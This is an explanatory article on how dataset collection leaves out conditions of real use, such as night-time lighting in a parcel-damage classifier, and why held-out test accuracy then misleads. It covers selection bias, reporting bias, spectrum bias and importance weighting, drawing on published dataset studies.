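# How data collection leaves out conditions of real use, and why test accuracy then misleads

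## The i.i.d. assumption and the data people actually collect

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a blood test result, to one of several categories. In machine learning, developers collect cases whose correct category they already know, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those categories. The developers then measure how often the rule is right on further cases and use the result to predict how well the rule will work in practice. That prediction depends on an assumption about where the cases came from, and ordinary data collection often violates it.

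Suppose a delivery company wants to use photographs to identify damaged parcels so that staff can set them aside. Its employees photograph parcels at one depot, in daylight, and label each picture by hand as showing a damaged or undamaged parcel. Developers train a classifier on these pictures, and the company then runs it day and night.

### Examples, error and the held-out test

An example is a pair (x, y). Here x is the input, one photograph, and y is the label, the correct answer for that photograph. A classifier is a function f that returns a label f(x) for any input x. On a set S of n examples its error rate is the share it gets wrong:

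error(S, f) = (number of examples in S with f(x) ≠ y) / n

Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

A program could reach perfect accuracy on the examples it was built from by storing them, so developers fit it to one part of the collection, the training set, and measure its accuracy on the rest, the held-out test set. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, machine learning depends on this simple practice, in which developers may do anything with the training set and then rank the results by accuracy on the test set. Researchers compared new techniques for years on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes as now essentially solved. That success is limited to digits in the collection, and it doesn't show whether the same programs could read a smudged house number on a wet parcel.

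### Two distributions

A probability distribution here describes which cases can occur and how often. Two distributions matter for the parcel company. The target distribution, P, describes the inputs and correct labels that the classifier will receive in its intended use. The collected distribution, Q, is the one that the training and test data came from. For the parcels, P includes photographs from every hour of the day, while Q includes only those taken in daylight. P and Q differ because of selection, the process that determines which cases enter the dataset.

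The company wants a low error rate under P, which is the chance that f(x) differs from y when a case comes from P. The held-out test estimates the error rate under Q. The standard setting assumes that P and Q are the same. In the university course slides *Benchmarks & Evaluation*, Beery (2026) writes this assumption as an equation between the training and test distributions, and contrasts it with real use, where the data may differ in weather, city or source of measurement.

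The data are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that, once the distribution is known, one example does not help predict another. A depot worker who takes eight pictures of the same crushed box from different angles violates this assumption. The pictures form a cluster, a group of similar examples from one source, and together they carry little more information than one picture would. If the developers then split the collection at random, some of the eight will probably land in the training set and some in the test set, so the test will include a parcel that the algorithm has already seen in training.

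"Identically distributed" means that all the examples come from the same distribution. Collection itself can violate this, for instance if the staff take half the photographs in June and the rest in December with a new camera. A difference between the conditions of collection and those of use is more serious. Suppose the company randomly selects parcels handled in daylight at its one depot, photographs each of them once and splits the pictures at random. The pictures are then an i.i.d. sample from Q, and the held-out test is a sound measurement of the error rate under Q. But the sample contains no night photographs, so nobody can calculate the classifier's error rate on them from the collected examples alone.

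### Omitted dimensions

An omitted dimension is a condition that varies in real use but, in the collected data, stays constant, covers too narrow a range, or correlates with the label.

Every picture in the parcel collection was taken during the day, so the light is constant. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a similar problem in driving. A company trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine, which drew all of the roadside with the same simple texture. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed in a real car.

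The range of distances could easily be too narrow. If the depot's staff always stood a metre or two from the parcel, the collection would include some variation in distance, but no views from a camera mounted just above a conveyor belt. The textbook describes a similar case, in which a face detector worked on all the benchmarks but failed on close-ups where the face filled the picture. Its training set had no such images.

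Some conditions do vary in the data, but they vary together with the label. The textbook's writers describe a startup, which some of them advised, that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was harder to get than blood from patients, so the startup asked students on a university campus to donate blood and used them as the healthy group. The writers told the startup that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but that this would mean very little because the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity and alcohol consumption. A depot would make the same mistake if its staff photographed damaged parcels on the claims desk and intact ones on the belt.

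These anecdotes include no names or measurements, and they define the forms without showing how common each is. The chapter also retells, without citing a source, a popular story about a US Army detector that was meant to find tanks in a forest but learned to tell trees with shadows from trees without them, because the photographers took one set of pictures in the early morning and the other at noon.

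### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the collected data and the distribution of the data encountered in use. Researchers classify it by which part of the distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change but the relation of label to input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, night photographs start to arrive, but a crushed corner still counts as damage. Under label shift, the share of each label changes but the cases within each label look the same as before, as when a careless new haulier doubles the number of dented boxes. Under concept shift, the meaning of the label changes, as when the company decides that a torn address sticker now counts as damage.

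Some restriction of this kind is necessary. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case of a cat and dog classifier, where each picture remains as frequent as before but every label flips. Nobody could detect this change from unlabelled pictures, and no training method could prepare for it.

The categories are assumptions about a problem, and real cases do not always fit neatly into one. For example, the depot photographs damaged parcels on the claims desk. If every photograph shows clearly whether the parcel is damaged, P(y | x) is the same in the collected data and in use, so this is covariate shift. If some photographs are ambiguous, P(y | x) changes too, because a desk in the background always means damage in the collected data but is unrelated to damage in use.

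The standard correction for covariate shift can fix the proportions of conditions that were collected, but it cannot make up for a condition that was left out. Developers weight each collected example by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the collection. The weighted average of the mistakes under Q then equals the plain average under P. Suppose that a tenth of another depot's pictures were taken at night, compared with half of those in use, and that its night pictures are typical of night pictures in general. Each night picture would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daylight picture about 0.56. The original collection has no night pictures, so the ratio's denominator is zero and there are no examples to weight. Night pictures are in the support of P, the set of cases that have a non-zero chance of being drawn from it, but not in the support of Q.

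### Whether a true distribution exists

Textbooks often call P the "true" distribution, but several researchers doubt that one exists. This matters because we can only say that a dataset leaves something out by comparing it with some fuller standard.

Torralba and Efros make an early version of this point about computer vision in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They remark that a bias-free picture of the visual world makes little sense without naming the observer and the task, since a wandering person perceives a quite different world from a wandering bird. Their working definition is the detection of common objects in the environments that people typically encounter. But measuring how far a dataset departs from that world would require a record of the world, which would be another dataset with possible biases of its own, so they settle for comparing datasets with one another.

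A dataset does not identify the distribution it came from. Given any finite set of photographs and one new photograph, a mathematician can write down a distribution that could have produced the set and that gives the new photograph almost any probability. So "i.i.d." is a claim about how the examples were drawn, and inspecting the examples alone cannot establish it. The claim has a clear basis when a company draws parcels at random from a warehouse list, but often nobody drew a sample at all. Many large datasets do not come from designed experiments or surveys, as the statisticians' magazine Amstat News (2015) pointed out, and a random data-generating process may then be an implausible assumption.

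Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, take the harder line that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption even in principle. They complain that people use the phrase "out-of-distribution" to explain whatever happens. If a model does badly on new data, it had overfitted to its training data; if it does well, it is capable of "transfer learning". Their alternative compares two finite sets of examples, the data in hand (S_in) and the data to come (S_out):

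L(S_out, f) ≤ L(S_in, f) + dissim(S_out, S_in)

L is the average loss, a score that grows with the size of the mistakes, and the last term measures how much the two sets differ. We can then use probability to describe when that term is small.

They make the last term explicit for one family of methods. These methods fit the training data exactly, and among all the functions that do so they choose the one with the smallest norm, a measure of the function's size. The training loss is then zero, and (with squared loss, in the best-behaved function spaces) the loss on the new set is at most the product of two factors. One is the increase in squared norm needed to fit the new examples as well as the old. The other measures how large a function of fixed norm can become on the new inputs while staying at zero on every old input. The result goes back to the 1950s, and its second factor comes close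 to describing an omitted dimension without using probability. If a function can be zero on all the daylight photographs and still take large values on the night ones, the daylight photographs do very little to determine what the classifier does at night.

The reformulation removes an unverifiable premise, but predicting the loss on S_out before the night shift begins still requires an assumption about what S_out will contain. Raginsky and Recht accept that some such assumption is unavoidable.

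A narrower objection concerns predictions about people. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, accept that a distribution can be a useful idealisation for something as stable as a gambling device. In social settings, they argue, the supposedly true distribution depends on which population and years one chooses to count. If only three people in a large credit file share a favourable profile and two of them defaulted, it would be absurd to call two in three the true default rate for such people, and one more case would change the rate considerably. They also trained pairs of models to predict income from US census data, one on 2017 alone and one on 2014 to 2017, and applied both to 2018. In the four largest states, about a tenth of the predictions differed by at least 10% between the two models, even when the models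 were carefully tuned. The choice of years hardly affected overall accuracy, so the result is more about what the models predict for particular individuals than about how good the models are.

They then show that learning theory can do without the distribution. Suppose someone draws a training set, without replacement, from an urn containing a finite number of cases. If the training set is large enough, the error rate on it is close to the error rate on the whole urn in the vast majority of possible draws, and this holds at once for all the classifiers in a class of limited complexity. The proof only requires counting draws. But the result covers only the cases in the urn, so it still matters how the data were collected. If the urn holds only daylight parcels, the theorem doesn't cover parcels at night. Adding night parcels to the urn doesn't fix this if the training set still comes from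 the day shift, because such a set is not a typical draw from the urn.

A good reply to the sceptics, which most of them could accept, is that the intended use determines P. The company can write down that it means every parcel that passes the cameras at its depots between January and December, at all hours, with the label a trained inspector would give with the parcel in hand. That is a finite list of cases, although nobody could compile it until December, and P is the frequency of each kind of case in it. This definition doesn't assume a hidden mechanism that generates parcels, and it specifies the observer and the task, as Torralba and Efros require. It also means that what a dataset omits depends on the intended use. If the company runs the classifier only on the day shift, the same daylight collection omits no relevant lighting conditions.

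The reply depends on how well the use is described. "Detect damaged parcels" doesn't specify which depots, which cameras, how many years or whose standard of damage, so two engineers could disagree about whether snow on the lens is an omitted dimension without either being wrong. Höltgen and Williamson similarly complain that people commonly use the word "generalisation" without saying to which population. When nobody states the use, the available data tend to determine it; *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) says that a dataset implicitly determines which problem practitioners end up solving. Even a careful description cannot establish in advance how often rare combinations will occur, such as black plastic wrapping, rain and a failing lamp.

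Using a classifier can also change the cases it receives. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a hypothetical lender whose model links Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Similarly, parcel drivers who learn that the camera photographs only the top of a box could start loading boxes with the dented side down. P then depends partly on the classifier, so a description of the use written before installation cannot fully specify P.

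## How a condition drops out while data is collected

The parcel company left out night photographs without deciding to. Its day shift had time to use the camera, a few thousand pictures seemed enough, and the company started labelling. Dimensions are often omitted this way, through a series of reasonable decisions about where to find cases, how to record them, what to call them and which ones to discard. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that distribution shift is only a symptom of how people create, collect and curate data. The company can find that night photographs are missing by comparing P and Q, but it would have to look at the staff rota to find out why.

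Torralba and Efros suggest four kinds of bias to explain why image classifiers did much worse on other datasets than on the one that supplied their training images. They do not assign them to stages of collection, but the match is fairly close:

| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The source favours certain images, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search | Choice of source |
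| Capture | Photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways | Capture |
| Category or label | Categories have vague boundaries, so different people give the same thing different labels | Labelling |
| Negative set | The examples of "everything else" do not represent the rest of the world | Choice of source, for the cases outside the category |

The list leaves out cleaning, the step in which collectors remove faulty or difficult cases. Cleaning is a second round of selection, and it can remove conditions that remained after the first.

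### Choosing a source

Collectors usually start with the cases they can reach. A hospital uses its own scans, which come from its own machines and its local population. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook Fairness and Machine Learning, describes an early example from speech recognition called TIMIT, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded in the 1980s. It contains about five hours of recorded speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 people. Its makers paid attention to dialect, and distinguished eight dialect regions of the United States. But most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, the "TI" in TIMIT. Of the 630 speakers, 70 per cent were men and 578 were white.

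A source like this looks varied to the people who work with it. The TIMIT researchers heard hundreds of different voices, and nothing in the recordings showed that people from outside the company were missing.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became a standard in computer vision, also relied on images that were convenient to collect. Its creators took nouns from a database of English words, searched for them on the web and on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid crowd workers to check whether each result showed the thing named. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, but they could only accept or reject what the search had returned, so they could not add pictures from countries it had missed.

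In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) measured the geographic skew in two image collections. They used surrounding text and web addresses to try to identify the country each picture came from. Of the roughly 9 million photographs in Open Images, they could locate about 2 million. More than 32% of these came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe, while 1% came from China and 2% from India. In ImageNet, about 45% of the located pictures came from the United States, about 1% from China and about 2% from India. The exact percentages are uncertain because the located pictures may differ from the rest, and the team could locate a smaller share of ImageNet than of Open Images. They thought this was unlikely to change the broad pattern.

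Newer collections, which take both pictures and captions from the web, have a similar geography. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three of them in *Where Do Images Come From?*. They took English captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a kitchen, and used a language model to find place names and match them to countries. They then removed pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share of the images had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of its economy. The correlation with population, which they checked in one of the three datasets, was only 0.26.

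The choice of caption language partly determines which places appear in the data. When Basu and colleagues looked at Spanish captions, South America's share rose to 26.4%. A team that keeps only English captions because its members read English therefore discards most of the pictures from South America, probably without discussing geography. Counting pictures per country can also overstate how well a country is covered. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the English data, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

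*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a slightly different ranking, based on a simpler count of country names in the captions of another large web collection. The United States came first among images that contained a person, with 603,457, but third among all images. The American share may look smaller in this count because a search for country names misses captions that say only "Chicago". The study still found a strong skew towards industrialised and English-speaking countries.

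This skew matters when an object's appearance depends on where it is. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from homes at different income levels around the world. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. It was also about 10% lower on items from households with incomes below $50 a month than on items from those with more than $3,500 a month. Richer and poorer homes differ in their objects, rooms and lighting, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the gap.

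Shankar and colleagues asked volunteers in Hyderabad, India, to use web search to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures as chain mail. Search engines rely partly on image classifiers, so the test may have left out pictures that were even harder to classify.

### Taking the picture

People collecting data are especially likely to overlook conditions that don't affect their own ability to recognise an object. A depot worker recognises a crushed box in bright or dim light, close up or across the hall, upright or on its side. Since these differences don't affect the job, nobody thinks to record them, and the form that goes with the photographs has no column for lighting, distance or angle.

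People are slightly slower to name an object when it is rotated. In an experiment in *Components of action representations evoked when identifying manipulable objects*, participants named pictures of objects that have a typical upright view. They took 1,139 milliseconds on average when the object was upright and 1,168 when it was rotated, and they made errors in only 1.5% of cases overall. The 29-millisecond difference is statistically detectable, but a person sorting parcels would not notice it.

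People strongly prefer some views of an object to others. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) describes four experiments in which Palmer, Rosch and Chase demonstrated this in 1981 with 15 familiar objects. In the first, participants ranked 12 photographs of each object, taken from the front, back, side and top and from angles in between. In the second, they heard an object's name, imagined it and described which of its surfaces they could see. In the third, they photographed each object from the viewpoint they liked best, and independent judges estimated how much of each surface was visible.

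Participants preferred much the same view in all three tasks: an oblique angle, such as a three-quarter view, that shows several surfaces at once. The fourth experiment tested whether this preference was related to recognition. Participants named each object from its most preferred view, its least preferred view and two in between, and they answered faster the closer the view was to the preferred one. Palmer, Rosch and Chase called these preferred views canonical.

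Participants in the earlier study could only rank a fixed set of photographs, so Blanz and colleagues let 64 people turn three-dimensional computer models freely. They asked them to choose the view that would give customers the best impression in a brochure. The choices again fell into a few clusters. Most people showed a cow from the front left or front right, with the camera only slightly above the ground. Participants chose views of aircraft from both above and below, but they chose only views from above for the other objects whose viewing heights the paper plots.

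None of these experiments studied people collecting training data, and a picture for a brochure is meant to be flattering. A worker documenting a dent might well photograph a box from underneath. The results apply more directly to photographs from the web, because people often take several pictures and publish the one they like. If they prefer the same angles as the participants did, a collection of these photographs will contain few chairs from below or cars from directly above, even if it includes millions of pictures.

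Individual datasets also have their own biases. Torralba and Efros found that cars in Caltech-101 tended to appear from the side, while another dataset included many partly hidden cars. They also remark that some capture bias may be the same across datasets. Their method would miss such a bias because it compares datasets with one another. If all photographers avoid the same angle, every dataset will lack it and the comparison will show no difference.

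Asking for a particular kind of example can also narrow the range of examples collected. Groh notes that collections of facial expressions consist mainly of posed faces, so spontaneous expressions fall outside what a classifier trained on them has learned. An actor asked to look angry will usually produce an expression anyone can recognise, while angry people in a meeting often try not to show it.

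Researchers have noticed many of these habits and tried to correct them. Torralba and Efros describe almost every new image dataset as a reaction to the faults of earlier ones. COIL-100 contained photographs of a hundred household objects on a black background, and later collections of professional photographs added more complicated scenes. Caltech-101 replaced the professional photographs with images from the web, but usually had a single object in the centre. MSRC and LabelMe then introduced scenes with many objects. Torralba and Efros conclude that the new datasets still had much the same biases in different forms. One likely reason is that collectors correct the faults they have seen, and so don't react to a condition that every previous dataset also held constant.

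### Labelling, and what people leave unsaid

A label usually records one fact about a case and leaves out everything else the labeller could see. The depot's staff enter "damaged" or "undamaged". They can see when a picture is dark, but the form has no field for that, so the developers can't later count the dark pictures without looking at them all again. Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, point out that many datasets are now too large to check by hand. They describe Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. After other researchers found offensive categories and images in it, its creators withdrew it, partly because they had no way to find all the harmful content.

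Vague categories can remove variation too. Torralba and Efros mention that one labeller may write "grass" where another writes "lawn". If labellers use "lawn" for gardens and "grass" for fields, a developer who collects everything labelled "grass" gets no gardens, even though the original pictures included them. According to Biderman and Scheirer, almost all datasets in common use have only one label per example, from one person. With one label per box, a box that half of the depot's inspectors would call damaged looks as certain in the records as a box that a forklift has flattened.

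The list of categories also reflects the people who drew it up. The benchmark version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are breeds of dog and three are kinds of person (bridegroom, baseball player and scuba diver). When Shankar and colleagues asked volunteers in Hyderabad for pictures from their own communities, the volunteers had difficulty with some categories, such as "infielder" in baseball. New pictures from India could not have fixed this, because the categories themselves were based on an American setting.

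Web datasets often use captions in place of labels, and captions systematically leave things out. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, define reporting bias as the possible difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006, they counted 18,455,030 uses of phrases such as "her eyes" or "my eye" and 47,216 uses of the same phrases with "spleen". People mentioned eyes about 390 times as often, though practically everyone has both.

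Text can mention rare events more often than common ones. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" about 725,000 times and "hugged" about 610,000 times. For people, "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" only 23,997 times. Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of accidents with actual figures. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 2.7 mentions for each motorcycle crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough because web text isn't limited to one country or one year.

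Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave facts out. The first is a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described: speakers give as much information as the listener needs and leave out what the listener already knows, so nobody mentions "the man with two legs". The second is interest, which can override the first. A report on a forest fire covers the houses that burned, even if everyone expected them to burn, and leaves out the chipmunks. Trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's left arm, go unmentioned even when they are unusual. The two researchers chose the counts as examples to show that the effect exists. Measuring how widespread it is would require real-world frequencies for a great many things, which nobody has.

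*The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours people say objects have with the colours that appear next to those objects in text. On all but one measure, the text matched people's answers less well for objects with a single typical colour, where the answer is most obvious, than for objects that come in several colours.

Captions omit most of what is in a picture. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) uses a set of 500 photographs in which annotators had marked every object. The photographs had an average of about eight main objects, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues argue that someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will normally write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" suggests that the position matters. They searched for keywords in LAION, a collection of web images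 with captions, and checked samples of 100 by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of its captions describe where one thing is in relation to another, 1.7% give a number of objects, and 0.1% state that something is absent. For comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

Annotators' instructions strongly affect what they record. Kamath and colleagues found that, for the same photographs, the instructions from two newer projects produced two to three times as many statements about number and position as the original instructions. The annotators could evidently see these things but left them out because they had no reason to write them down. The researchers connect this gap with models' poor performance on questions about number and position.

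Reporting bias also makes omitted conditions harder to find, because captions are often the only index to a large collection. Basu and colleagues could not assign a location to 55.1% of the captions in the English part of Re-LAION, a revised version of LAION, because the captions gave no hint of one. The figure was 83.0% for kitchens and 19.8% for flags. People mention a country more often when they photograph its flag than when they photograph their own kitchen. The geographic percentages above therefore come only from captions that mention or hint at a place. If people in some countries mention their location more readily than people in others, the true shares could be higher or lower than the estimates.

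### Cleaning and the exclusion of hard cases

After labelling, collectors crop pictures, standardise their size and remove blurred or doubtful examples. These steps improve the data for some purposes, but each can eliminate all variation in a condition.

MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, went through several such steps. Its creators scaled each digit to a standard size and centred it, which removed most of the variation in size and position. People can easily read a seven in the corner of a page, so they would not see this change as a loss. According to *Datasets*, humans can recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST, while an older collection from the US Postal Service included a noticeable share that people could not read. A system that reads addresses in a sorting office would have to handle those illegible digits too.

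The MNIST creators also removed a difference between the training and test data. In the original collection, the training digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from high school students. The creators mixed the digits and split them again so that both sets included both groups of writers. This brought the data closer to the i.i.d. assumption and made it better for comparing methods. But the new split no longer tested whether a program trained on one group's handwriting could read the other's.

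TIMIT's makers also left people out at this stage. They recorded a small number of speakers with foreign accents or what the documentation calls extreme speech or hearing abnormalities, but did not include them on the published disc. In this case the documentation mentions the exclusion, but a researcher could not have discovered it from the recordings on the disc alone.

Dropping difficult cases is tempting because a dataset needs correct labels, and people are surest of a label when the case is clear. If the parcel company keeps only photographs on which three inspectors agree, its labels become more reliable, but it loses the shallow dents and the shadows that look like dents. The held-out test then consists of easy photographs too.

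In medicine this problem is called spectrum bias. The accuracy of a diagnostic test depends on how severe the disease is in the patients who have it, and on what other illnesses the people without it have. Researchers often want to know first whether a test works at all, so they compare patients who are clearly ill with healthy volunteers. Such a study leaves out early and mild cases, and people with similar symptoms from a different illness. Doctors most need a test for these patients, because the diagnosis is in doubt.

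An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease but only 60% of early ones. It correctly gives a negative result for 98% of healthy people, but for only 80% of people with a similar illness. A study of advanced cases and healthy volunteers would report a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test detects) of 95% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) of 98%.

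Now a clinic uses the test on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. Half of these are early cases, and half of the other 800 patients have the similar illness. Sensitivity falls to 77.5% and specificity to 89%. From the study's figures, the clinic would expect 10 missed cases and 16 false alarms. Instead, it gets 45 missed cases and 88 false alarms, about five times as many errors in total, although the test is the same. How far accuracy falls in a real clinic depends on how many difficult cases the study left out and how much worse the test does on them.

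The startup with the blood test used students as its healthy group. Even if it had instead recruited healthy men who matched its patients in age, diet and habits, the comparison group would still have included nobody with a different disease.

Healthy volunteers are a medical example of the unrepresentative negative set that Torralba and Efros describe. A dataset defines a category partly by examples of what does not belong to it, and no car dataset can include everything that is not a car. Torralba and Efros warn that poorly chosen negative examples can make a classifier overconfident and bad at telling similar things apart. In their tests, detection performance fell by about 20% on three popular datasets when they added negative examples from other datasets. The parcel company's negative examples are undamaged boxes. If the staff photograph mostly new ones, the collection will have no reused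 boxes with old tape and half-removed stickers, which are sound but look rather like damaged boxes.

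## What a held-out test measures and what it cannot

Suppose the parcel company keeps 10,000 of its daylight photographs out of training, and the classifier labels 97% of them correctly. If the photographs are independent draws from the collected distribution Q, the standard 95% interval for accuracy under Q is

97% ± 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000) = 97% ± 0.3 percentage points

The interval accounts for random variation in which photographs landed in the test set. If the company drew many test sets the same way and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy under Q.

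Suppose also that 30% of the parcels pass the cameras at night, and that the classifier is right about only 60% of those. Its accuracy in use is then

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 60% = 85.9%

Staff will see about 14 mistakes per hundred parcels, when they expected three from the test. The true accuracy is 11 points below the test result and far outside the interval, even though the company calculated the interval correctly.

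In practice the company doesn't know the 60%. Based on the test alone, the classifier could be wrong about every night parcel or right about all of them, so its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 67.9% (0.7 × 97%) to 97.9% (the same plus 30 points). Even calculating that range requires knowing from outside the test that night parcels make up 30% of use and that the daylight photographs resemble daylight parcels in use. Another 100,000 daylight photographs would make the 97% more precise but would not narrow the 30-point range.

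### Selection as a probability

Statisticians describe collection with a variable S, which is 1 if a case enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. The collected distribution is the target distribution restricted to the cases with S = 1:

Q(x, y) = P(x, y | S = 1)

By Bayes' rule, this equals

Q(x, y) = P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1)

Here P(S = 1 | x, y) is the chance of collecting a case with this input and label, and P(S = 1) is the share of all cases that the company collects. A kind of case with twice the average chance of collection is therefore twice as common in Q as in P. Rearranging gives

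P(x, y) = w(x, y) × Q(x, y), where w(x, y) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, y)

If we multiply both sides by 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and add up over all cases, the left side becomes the error rate in use and the right side becomes the average, under Q, of each mistake times its weight w. This is the weighting by p(x)/q(x) from the first section, written in terms of how the data were collected. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, prove this equality for any way of scoring mistakes, provided that P and Q have the same support.

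Imagine a second depot with the same classifier and a million parcels a year, 700,000 by day and 300,000 at night. Its staff photograph one daylight parcel in 100 and one night parcel in 1,000, chosen at random, which gives 7,000 daylight photographs and 300 night ones. The classifier makes 210 mistakes on the first group and 120 on the second. The plain error rate is 330 out of 7,300, or 4.5%. But each daylight photograph stands for 100 parcels and each night photograph for 1,000, so the estimated number of mistakes in use is

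210 × 100 + 120 × 1,000 = 141,000

That is 14.1% of a million parcels, which is the correct error rate.

The calculation works only if the company knows the chance that each kind of photograph is collected, and if that chance is above zero for every kind that occurs in use. Without the figure of one in 1,000, the company couldn't weight the night photographs. The original depot doesn't meet the second condition, because night photographs had no chance of being collected there. If the company weights only the photographs it has, it gets the error rate for daylight parcels, 3%, with no sign in the result that part of P is missing.

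Very small selection probabilities also make the corrected figure less certain. At the second depot, that figure depends mostly on 300 photographs and is uncertain by about two points either way, compared with half a point for the uncorrected one. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* describes the same problem in a 2022 analysis of active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Because the algorithm sets the selection probabilities, weighting can remove its bias exactly, but the weights add variance. According to Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, reweighting has large estimation errors when selection is strong and labelled data are limited.

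Often nobody set the chance of collecting each case in advance, but developers can estimate it if they have a list of all the cases. Cortes and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to divide the number of cases collected by the number on the list for each kind of input. A depot with a complete warehouse log could do this for every hour of the day. The depot would not need to know which unphotographed parcels were damaged, provided that damage itself did not affect which parcels staff photographed.

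### Selection that depends on the label

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) is about that proviso, and it sorts sample selection by what the selection depends on. The parcel examples here are invented.

| Collection depends on | Parcel example | Can the company correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | Staff photograph parcels chosen by lottery | There is no bias to correct |
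| Input only | Staff photograph more parcels by day than at night | Yes, with weights based on the input |
| Label only | Staff photograph every damaged parcel and one intact parcel in fifty | Yes, if it knows how common damage is in use |
| Input and label together | Customers send in photographs of damage that annoys them | Not without data on what else drove the selection |

Selection that depends only on the input produces covariate shift, which Zadrozny considers the most important case in practice. For this case to hold, the input must include everything that influenced selection. Suppose the staff photograph only parcels from one careful haulier, and the photographs don't show who the haulier was. A faint dark line on a box might then usually be a shadow in the collected photographs but a crease in real use. For selection to depend only on the input, the company would have to give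 the classifier the haulier's name as well as the picture.

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *INCONVENIENT*, a set of tests for models trained on convenience samples, summarise the earlier work more strictly. They say that reweighting can correct selection on the input, but that selection that depends on the label is not identifiable from the biased sample. Zadrozny lists selection on the label alone as correctable if we know from another source how common each label is. The two accounts are compatible if we consider where the chances of collection come from. A warehouse log shows what share of night parcels the staff photographed, but it can't show what share of damaged parcels they photographed, because nobody inspected the rest. If somebody recorded the chances of collection when collecting the data, it doesn't matter whether those chances depend on the input, the label or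 both.

Zadrozny also separates the effect of selection on training from its effect on testing. From the Adult census dataset, she drew biased training sets in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as people over 30. She trained several kinds of classifier on these sets and tested them on an unbiased test set. With logistic regression, which estimates P(y | x) directly, the harm from biased training data shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, which makes a simplifying assumption about how the inputs are related, the error rate rose as she added biased examples.

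Some methods can learn the right rule from a skewed collection, as long as every kind of input has some chance of selection. But an accuracy figure is an average over all inputs, so a skewed collection skews it whatever the method. Zadrozny therefore argues that correcting the test matters more than correcting the training. She checked the correction, a weighted average, on records of charity donors whose average gift was 15.62. She selected donors with high incomes three times as often as those with low incomes, and repeated the selection 1,000 times. The plain average of the selected gifts was consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on 15.62, though they varied slightly more between selections than the plain averages did.

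### Rain forecasts with known chances of collection

Heavy rain is rare, so people who build datasets for short-term rain forecasting often include more wet periods than occur in nature. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues tested how this affects results in their preprint *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026). Their model takes three satellite images of part of Germany, covering half an hour, and generates radar maps of rain for the next half hour. A sequence's chance of entering the dataset rose with the amount of rain that actually fell, so selection depended on the label. A completely dry sequence had a 0.4% chance. The procedure accepted 425,713 of about 6.2 million training candidates and stored each one's chance of acceptance.

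The team built two test sets of 122,644 sequences each from 2020, one with the same preference for rain and one drawn uniformly. They compared the area where the model forecast rain with the area where radar observed it, so a ratio above 1 means too much forecast rain. For the lightest rain they scored, the ratios for two versions of the model were:

| Training data | Uniform test set | Wet test set | Wet test set, reweighted |
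|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wet | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| Uniform | 1.38 | 0.59 | 1.37 |

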